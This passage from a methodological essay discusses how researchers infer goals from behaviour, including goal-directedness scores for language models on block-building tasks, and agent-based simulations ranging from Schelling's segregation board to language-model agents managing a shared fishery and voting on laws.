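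Both points are correct, but the second doesn't make the measure too permissive. A score of zero means that the behaviour provides no evidence of the goal, and MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may still be goal-directed without such evidence. Putting cheese back into the maze would show which mice want it.

A mouse that wrongly expects cheese is a harder case. It may search every corner of the maze and still score zero, although its behaviour is good evidence that it wants something. People could infer the goal of the student who looked behind a building for a Mexican food truck that wasn't there. To score the mouse properly, the observer has to calculate utilities from the mouse's beliefs about the maze. Biehl and Virgo's framework and that of McGregor and colleagues allow this, but they also allow many more possible interpretations.

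Rajcic and Søgaard also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it runs. The score is zero if utility depends only on where the mouse ends up, but it can be positive if utility also depends on the route. They are right that the answer depends on the choice of variables. MacDermott and colleagues point out that, at the extreme, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the "goal" of performing its own actions.

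### How finely to specify a goal

A mouse that runs to a piece of blue cheese may want that piece, any blue cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that there is no general way to tell a goal from a slightly more specific one.

An observer can often tell two particular candidate goals apart. If the maze contains only blue cheese and the mouse runs to it 80% of the time, "cheese" and "blue cheese" both score 0.19. If cheddar is then added on the other side and the mouse still chooses the blue cheese 80% of the time, "blue cheese" scores 0.19 and "cheese" scores 0, because both directions lead to cheese.

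Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran a similar test on a language model that moved through a grid described in text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached its destination every time. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. The model was evidently drawn to the key even when it did not need the key to reach its destination.

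However, no series of tests can rule out every finer distinction, and the score doesn't favour coarse goals. If the observer lets utility depend on the kind of cheese as well as on whether the mouse gets any, the best score can't fall, because the utility function can ignore the kind. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent can affect its final goal only through some intermediate result, it scores at least as high for the intermediate result as for the final goal. The objection therefore refutes the idea that behaviour picks out one exact goal. It matters less to an observer who only needs to know whether the mouse will take the cheddar.

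### Two mice

In the last example, two mice smell the cheese, see which way the other decides to go, and choose at the same moment. Each decision depends on the other, so the causal diagram contains a loop, which MacDermott and colleagues' definition does not allow. Game theorists can look for equilibria, in which neither mouse would gain by changing its strategy alone. Rajcic and Søgaard object that this requires assumptions about whether the mice cooperate, and that the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

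The loop arises partly because the example has each mouse react to a decision that the other is making at the same instant, which neither can do. If each reacts to the other's previous move, the loop disappears. An observer who knows the second mouse's rule can then treat that rule as part of the first mouse's environment. The computation is also small, since two mice with two moves each can produce only four combinations.

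The first mouse's choice still depends on what it expects the second to do. Suppose there is a large piece of cheese on the left and a small one on the right, and the second mouse usually takes the large piece. If the first mouse goes right 80% of the time, an observer who leaves out the second mouse will conclude that the first avoids large pieces of cheese. If the observer's model includes the second mouse, the same choices make sense as a way to get something to eat. When many agents all reason about one another, a good enough model may require too much computation, and the objection is then a serious practical one.

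### Ability and willingness

An agent may also fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's abilities for a given goal:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result with the agent's abilities − random result)

In one task, a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10%. When there are four blocks to choose from, a random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair averages 17 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 16.8 cm if it tries its best, but its towers average 16.2 cm. Its score is its actual improvement over a random pair divided by the improvement it is capable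 of, which is 1.2 / 1.8, or 0.67. A model that measured badly but did its best would score 1.

To find out what each model could do, the researchers tested it on the parts of the task separately. They asked it to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts in which a builder made similar errors and chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of similar height, building the towers despite random disturbances and distracting text, and doing all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

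They tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in spring 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and started building anyway. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the tower, which lowered its score.

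Longer conversations don't fully explain the shortfall. Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation than when left to do the whole task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers a little, but not to the level it was capable of. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as a sign that goal-directedness is an intrinsic property of a model. A model's score on one task evidently helps predict its scores on the others, but the tasks all used blocks and shared several parts, so they are narrow evidence for a general trait. A low score may also reflect a different goal. Developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, and a model that stops measuring early may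 be pursuing that goal well. The method measures only commitment to the goal in the prompt, not to the agent's other goals.

Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that this approach could handle cases such as a stone that "wants" cheese but can't move. But the stone's best result is the same as its random one, so the formula becomes 0/0 and gives no score.

### Looking inside

If goals are internal causes, researchers should be able to find them in a system whose workings they can inspect. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks do not encode goals directly, since different weights can serve the same goal. The result is weak evidence, because a better method of reading the weights might have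 succeeded.

Arghal and colleagues had more success with the activity inside their language model. They used it to reconstruct a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and its destination, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. But the prompt had already told the model where its destination was, so the map shows that the model represented the place, not that a goal of reaching it caused the moves. To test this, researchers would need to alter the represented destination and see whether the moves changed to match.

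### What an inferred selection rule means

Suppose an observer infers from many trips that the agent in the corridor weighs reward against distance and values the library at 2 more than the café. If goals are causes, the observer is claiming that a mechanism in the agent compares the two places, stores the winner as its current goal and steers by it. This claim could be false even if every prediction based on it came true, because the agent might instead have a stored response for every situation.

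On Stalnaker's view, the rule describes what the agent is disposed to do, including in situations nobody has observed. The rule would be wrong if a heavy bag didn't move the agent's point of indifference as predicted. It can be right even if the agent has no separate comparing process, so a one-level and a two-level description that agree in every possible situation describe the same dispositions.

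For Dennett, the rule is right to the extent that it makes prediction easier. Whether the agent with the stack of goals "really" changed its goal at position 7, or had one complicated goal throughout, depends on which description is more useful. The formal methods express this idea in different ways. Orseau and colleagues would assign the rule a probability that depends on the observer's prior, and MacDermott and colleagues would score how much better than chance it predicts behaviour. For McGregor and colleagues, it would be one of many permissible attributions.

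People who hold these views can agree about where the agent will go next but disagree about how to change its behaviour. If the preference for the library is a cause of that behaviour, an engineer can look for it and weaken it, and the agent should then choose the café more often from every starting point. If the preference exists only in the observer's description, there may be no single part to adjust, and the engineer might have to change the agent's response at each position separately.

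## Studying emergent behaviour in simulation

Researchers can also build agents, run them together in a simulated environment and record what happens. They know the rules, but even simple rules can produce behaviour that is hard to predict, because each agent changes the situation in which the others act.

### How an agent-based simulation works

*Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation* (Gao, Lan and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent-based simulation as consisting of agents, an environment and the ways in which they interact. The researcher gives each agent a starting state and a rule for acting, which may be a list of if-then statements, an equation, a set of probabilities or a neural network. At each step the agents respond to their surroundings, and their actions change those surroundings. The researcher repeats the simulation from other starting points,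 changes one condition at a time, and records which patterns appear.

A simulation therefore still needs a decision model for each agent. Durán explains in *Computer simulations in science and engineering* (2019) that programmers usually write the agents' goals and ways of planning into the simulation, while the behaviour of the whole system emerges as the agents interact.

### Schelling's checkerboard

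The economist Thomas Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, asked how much segregation could result from people's separate choices about where to live. He scattered 138 pieces of two kinds, stars and zeros, over a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, and left the other squares empty. A piece's neighbours are the pieces on the eight squares around it. For each piece, let

q = neighbours of its own kind / all its neighbours

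If q is below one half, the piece moves to the nearest empty square where at least half of its neighbours will be of its own kind. Schelling did this by hand, taking the pieces in turn until q was at least one half for every piece.

At the start, 43 pieces wanted to move. On average, 53% of a zero's neighbours were zeros and 46% of a star's were stars. By the end, these figures had risen to about 83% and about 80%, and the number of pieces with no neighbour of the other kind had risen from 13 to 54. When Schelling started from the same board but moved the pieces in a different order, they separated even further.

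No piece had separation as its goal. On a full board, alternating diagonal lines of stars and zeros would give every piece away from the edges four neighbours of each kind, which is enough to satisfy it. The pieces end up separated because each move affects two neighbourhoods. When a star moves, its former star neighbours have one fewer star nearby and may now have to move too. Its arrival may also change the new neighbourhood so that fewer than half of a zero's neighbours are zeros.

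The final ratio of like to unlike neighbours depends strongly on the share of like neighbours each piece requires. The ratio was below 1.5 to one when pieces required only about a third of their neighbours to be like themselves, and at least four to one when they required half or more. A higher requirement makes more pieces move at the start, takes each of them to a place with more of its own kind, and causes more of the others to move in turn.

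### Different rules, similar patterns

Schelling also tried pieces that wanted three neighbours of their own kind and did not care how many of the other kind they had nearby. Just over 75% of their neighbours ended up being of their own kind, and 38% of the pieces had no neighbour of the other kind, compared with 39% under the first rule. Someone who saw only the final boards could hardly tell whether the pieces disliked being outnumbered or just wanted some neighbours of their own kind. Schelling warned that one usually can't infer individual motives from such patterns.

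Watching individual pieces would show which rule they follow. A piece with three like neighbours and five unlike ones moves under the first rule and stays under the second. A piece with two like neighbours and no unlike ones does the reverse.

*The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience* (Boke, Sorochkin and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 variants of the movement rule on a much larger board. In 14 variants, the pieces separated once their demand passed a threshold, usually between 35% and 50%, and stayed separated at higher demands. In 20 variants, they separated at moderate demands but stayed mixed at very high ones, because so few squares could satisfy any piece. In another 10, they stayed mixed at every demand. In the last 10, the outcome depended on how far the pieces searched for a new place.

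The 54 rules led to only three kinds of outcome, but a small change to a rule could change the outcome. When there were plenty of empty squares, pieces that searched nearby began to separate at a demand of about 45%, while pieces that searched the whole board at random did so at about 35%. Two populations with the same preference about neighbours, a demand of 40%, could therefore end up with different patterns.

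### The case for simulation

Rajcic and Søgaard prefer simulation to measuring goal-directedness. They compare simulation to teaching people to fly in a flight simulator, where mistakes do no harm. They argue that researchers can use a simulation to study an agent's persistence, its sensitivity to norms and its causal interventions without first assuming that it has an internal goal.

In the corridor, a researcher could push a simulated agent back several steps and record how often it resumes its course. They could put up a sign asking visitors to stay out of the library and see whether this changes the agent's behaviour. Or they could lock the library and see whether the agent fetches a key.

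Rajcic and Søgaard also cite work by El-Gaby and colleagues, who found that brain activity in mice tracked the animals' progress through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard interpret this to mean that the mice could reach a goal without representing it explicitly. If artificial agents work in a similar way, searching for stored goals could miss behaviour that is easy to see in a simulation.

The main advantage of simulation is that a researcher can return an agent to the same state and change a single thing, which is impossible with a real person. The researcher still has to choose how to describe what the agent persists in doing, for example as "go to the library" or "go right".

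### Agents that set their own goals

Schelling's pieces always have the same goal, but some simulated agents choose new goals during the simulation. Suppose an agent can practise an easy task, a hard one or an impossible one, and always chooses the task at which it will improve most. Each round of practice removes half of its remaining errors at the easy task, a tenth at the hard task and none at the impossible one.

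If the agent starts out failing completely at all three tasks, it practises the easy task three times, then the hard task five times, then returns to the easy one. It never tries the impossible one. The rule doesn't specify this sequence, and an observer might conclude that the agent had become bored with the easy task and later changed its mind.

In 2023, Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built Voyager, an agent that played the building game Minecraft and used the language model GPT-4 to choose its goals. GPT-4 proposed each new task after receiving a description of the agent's surroundings, its possessions, and the tasks it had completed or failed. GPT-4's standing instruction was to discover as many different things as possible.

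Voyager found 63 kinds of item in 160 rounds, 3.3 times as many as earlier agents. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's choice of tasks with a random one, the number of items fell by 93%. This experiment changes how the agent selects goals but not how it pursues them, so it isolates the effect of the selection rule.

Voyager chose its tasks under a standing instruction it had not chosen. Its decision model was therefore fixed in the same sense as that of Gershman's agent, which invents new objectives but always judges them by the same higher-order objective. GPT-4 had learned from a lot of text about Minecraft, so it may have ordered tasks sensibly more because of human players' advice than because of any general ability to invent goals.

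Gao and colleagues describe a simpler system, BabyAGI, which runs in an endless loop. A language model works through a list of tasks and updates the list, much as the agent in the corridor did with its stack of goals.

### Language models that share a lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, placed five language-model agents around a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each agent runs on its own copy of the same model (*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, 2025). Every month the agents privately decide how much to catch, then see and discuss one another's catches. The remaining stock doubles, up to the 100-ton limit, but collapses if less than 5 tons are left. A run lasts at most 12 months.

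If the lake starts full, the agents can each catch 10 tons a month indefinitely. If they each catch 12, 40 tons remain after the first month's catch and grow to 80. The second month's catch leaves 20 tons, which grow to 40. In the third month the agents empty the lake, which can happen without any of them wanting it.

The researchers tested fifteen models on the lake and on two mathematically equivalent problems, a shared pasture and a polluted river. The best, GPT-4o, lasted the full year in 8 of 15 runs, and most models never did. These models are now long out of date, so the scores say little about current ones. The more lasting contribution is the set of changes the researchers made to the simulation:

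- **No discussion.** When the agents could not talk to one another, they overused the resource by 22% more. Their conversations usually led them to agree on a limit.
- **A greedy newcomer.** After three months, an agent that cared only about its own profit joined four others. Full-year survival fell from 8 of 15 runs to 5, a difference small enough to be chance, but the average catch per agent also fell from 66 units to 35. In one run, the newcomer took a large catch at first and then reduced it after the others talked to it, which is the kind of sensitivity to norms that Rajcic and Søgaard have in mind.
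- **A reminder.** The researchers told each agent what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount. The resource then lasted four months longer on average. They credit the moral principle of asking "what if everybody does that?", but the reminder also contained the sustainable limit, so the agents no longer had to work it out.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) studies a later version of the game in which the agents make their own laws. An agent writes a law as a short computer program, a checker tests it, and the group votes. If a majority approves, the law takes effect and stays in force. Laws can limit catches, move savings from one agent to another, or expel a member. Each agent needs 7 units of fish per round and starves if it can't make up a shortfall from its savings.

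Rehm ran the game 40 times in each condition, with eight models from 2025 and 2026. When fish were plentiful, 52.5% of groups without laws lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 75% of groups with laws. This difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

In the harshest version, the lake's sustainable catch fell to 28 units, enough for only four of the five agents. Starvation occurred in every group without laws and in 39 of the 40 groups with them. Expelling one agent was the obvious remedy. Across all versions of the game, 16.9% of proposed laws would have expelled an agent named in the preview, but only 1.6% of those passed.

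Two changes to the harshest version each raised success to 11 of 40 groups. When the models could reason at greater length, all 11 successful groups removed members. When the community began with 100 units of savings, 10 of the 11 kept everyone and shared out the savings. A researcher who recorded only the number of successes would have missed this difference.

### Observers again

Schelling's pieces follow a rule that fits in one sentence, whereas a language model's rule is contained in billions of learned numbers. Researchers who study a society of language models choose only the model and its instructions, so they have to infer the rule from behaviour, as an outside observer would. They can, however, repeat the same situation as often as they like.

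Rehm used this by repeatedly presenting the models with versions of one law. When the preview named a member the law would expel immediately, 8% of votes were in favour. When the expulsion would come only in a later crisis, so that the preview showed no victim, 55% were. In another set of votes, adding one sentence could raise support for the voter's own removal from 2.5% to 91%. An observer who used either of the last two figures to infer how much these agents value their own survival would badly mispredict the other.

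### Whether a simulation resembles anything real

Such sensitivity makes it risky to apply the results elsewhere. Rajcic and Søgaard use the philosopher Emily Sullivan's term "link uncertainty" for doubt about how well a model connects to the thing it represents. An agent that shares fish in a game may behave differently when it manages a company's budget. Rajcic and Søgaard also acknowledge that the population is always changing. Researchers can simulate how people use language-model agents today, but a simulation would have to anticipate future uses to remain useful.

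Many researchers use language models to stand in for people in simulations, which requires further evidence. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 such simulations. Fifteen were checked only subjectively, for example by asking people or another language model whether the behaviour seemed believable. None included the sensitivity analysis needed to show which settings the results depended on, and most relied on a single run.

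Some checks also tested the wrong thing. Researchers usually simulate social media to learn how a platform's design affects its users, but they often check whether the posts read like real ones. For most designs, it matters more whether the simulated users respond to one another as real users do. A language model may also have read about the event or experiment it is supposed to simulate, so it can repeat the known outcome without simulating the interactions that produced it.

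The fishing games avoid some of these problems, because the researchers ran them many times and were studying language models as agents in their own right. But it is still unclear whether the models would act the same way outside the game.

Simple models can be useful without being realistic. Larooij and Törnberg find Schelling's model of segregation insightful because it isolates a process that may occur in many settings, although they complain that it seems to leave out causes such as structural racism. Schelling set aside organised discrimination and income differences, though he thought both might matter more than the process he studied. His model shows that mild preferences are enough to produce segregation, but not that they caused it in any particular city.

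### The two strategies compared

| | Inferring a decision model | Simulating agents |
|---|---|---|
| What the researcher assumes | A family of possible rules, and usually the environment and the possible goals | A particular rule or language model for each agent, and an environment |
| What the researcher observes | The behaviour of a real agent | The behaviour of simulated agents and the patterns they form |
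| What the researcher can predict | The agent's next step or goal, and its response to a new situation if the model is right | Which patterns will appear as conditions change |
| What counts as failure | The model predicts new behaviour badly, or rival models fit equally well | The pattern fails to appear, depends on arbitrary settings, or does not match the real one |

Inference is better for questions about a particular agent, such as where the woman who turned round in the street will go next, while simulation is better for exploring what would happen if many people behaved like her or if the street were different. Both methods depend on assumed rules, and a rule can be wrong even when its results closely match the observed behaviour.

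### Using simulation to test and find rules

A researcher who has inferred a decision model can check it by simulating agents that follow it. For example, an observer might fit the switching model, with a switching probability of 0.1, to the agent that fetches a coffee from the café every morning and then walks to the library. Simulated agents that leave position 5 for the café and make no missteps turn back before reaching it on 34% of mornings, so ten mornings in a row without an early turn would occur only 1.5% of the time. If the real agent has never turned back early in ten mornings, the observer has good reason to doubt the model, even if it fits better than every other model on the list.

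Simulation also helps when nobody can calculate the probability of what they observed. Suppose a researcher sees a board on which 80% of the average piece's neighbours are of its own kind, and wants to infer θ, the share that the pieces demand. The final board depends on a long chain of moves, so there is no convenient formula for its probability. The researcher can instead draw a value of θ from a prior, run the simulation with it, and

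keep θ if |simulated share − observed share| ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance. After many runs, the values they have kept approximate the posterior distribution of θ. This is the simplest form of simulation-based inference. With a tolerance of five percentage points, a demand of one half would usually survive on a board like Schelling's. A demand of one third would not, since it led to shares below 60%. Newer methods train a neural network on simulated examples to estimate the posterior, much as Wantlin and colleagues trained one to infer goals from paths.

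The researcher in this example knows the form of the rule and has to find only one number. Joshua Epstein, a pioneer of agent-based modelling, has proposed searching for the rule itself, an approach he calls inverse generative social science. A researcher using this approach chooses a target pattern and a set of building blocks for rules, such as "count the neighbours of my own kind", "compare two numbers" and "move to the nearest empty square". An evolutionary algorithm combines these into many candidate rules and simulates a population following each one. It keeps the rules that produce patterns closest to the target, changes and recombines them, and repeats the process.

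This search resembles inverse planning, except that the evidence is a group pattern and the candidate rules don't have to be sensible plans for reaching a goal. A large set of building blocks can fit almost anything, as a very rich list of goals can, so the search has to favour simple rules, and researchers need to test those rules on new patterns. Before relying on the search, they can also try it in a recovery test.

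A successful search finds rules that could have produced the pattern, but the actual rule may not be among them. If the target were Schelling's segregated board, the search might return both a rule that agents move when unlike neighbours outnumber like ones and a rule that they move when they have too few like neighbours. The researcher could then try to distinguish the rules by observing individuals, such as people with three like neighbours and five unlike ones.

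### When a group acts as one agent

People often describe a group as though it were a single agent, as when they say that a country wants to pollute less. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose a test for when this is justified. They compare a detailed causal model of the members with a simpler model in which the group is one rational agent. The simpler model must predict the group's behaviour correctly both when nobody interferes and when someone changes the members or their circumstances. If λ is a change to the members and ω(λ) is the corresponding change to the single agent, the condition is

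P(group's behaviour after λ) = P(single agent's behaviour after ω(λ))

One of Jørgensen and colleagues' examples is a common type of learning program with two parts. An "actor" chooses actions that a "critic" will rate highly, while the critic tries to predict the reward each action will bring. Neither part aims at the reward itself, but if the critic predicts well, the pair behaves like a single agent that does. They prove that this description passes the test in a simple one-step case.

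They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. A citizen's utility was

aq − bq² − dQ²

where q is the country's own pollution, Q is the total for all countries, and a, b and d differ from person to person. In the simpler model, each country is one agent with a utility of the same form and parameters A, B and D. Given the total, its best choice is

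q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q

The researchers lowered many citizens' liking for pollution (a) by various amounts, as a tax might. They trained a neural network to translate these changes into changes in the countries' parameters. The table shows how far the simpler model's predictions were from the full simulation's result, compared with a baseline that always predicted the original pollution levels.

| How each country decides | Error of the simpler model | Error of the baseline |
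|---|---|---|
| Citizens pay for the effect of their votes on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One citizen, chosen at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

A country that decides in either of the first two ways behaves much like an agent with stable preferences. If a random citizen decides, the country's apparent preferences can change from one vote to the next, and describing it as a single agent is worse than assuming nothing has changed. Jørgensen and colleagues present this as a proof of concept. They chose the form of the countries' utility for simplicity, and it closely matches the form of the citizens' utility, which probably made the task easier than it would be with real countries.

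They also prove that, under certain conditions, a group can't be an agent in any interesting sense if its members never change their policies when the way the world around them works changes. For example, a person changes policy if they fish less after learning that the fish are breeding more slowly. Schelling's pieces follow the same rule whatever happens, so where the conditions hold, the board is not an agent that wants segregation.

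Language-model agents can respond to such changes, so the theorem does not rule out treating Rehm's five agents as one. When fish were plentiful, an observer who treated a group with laws as a single agent trying to prevent starvation would have predicted the outcome correctly in 30 of 40 runs. In the harshest version, the observer would have been right in 1 of 40 runs, unless they also assumed that this agent planned badly.
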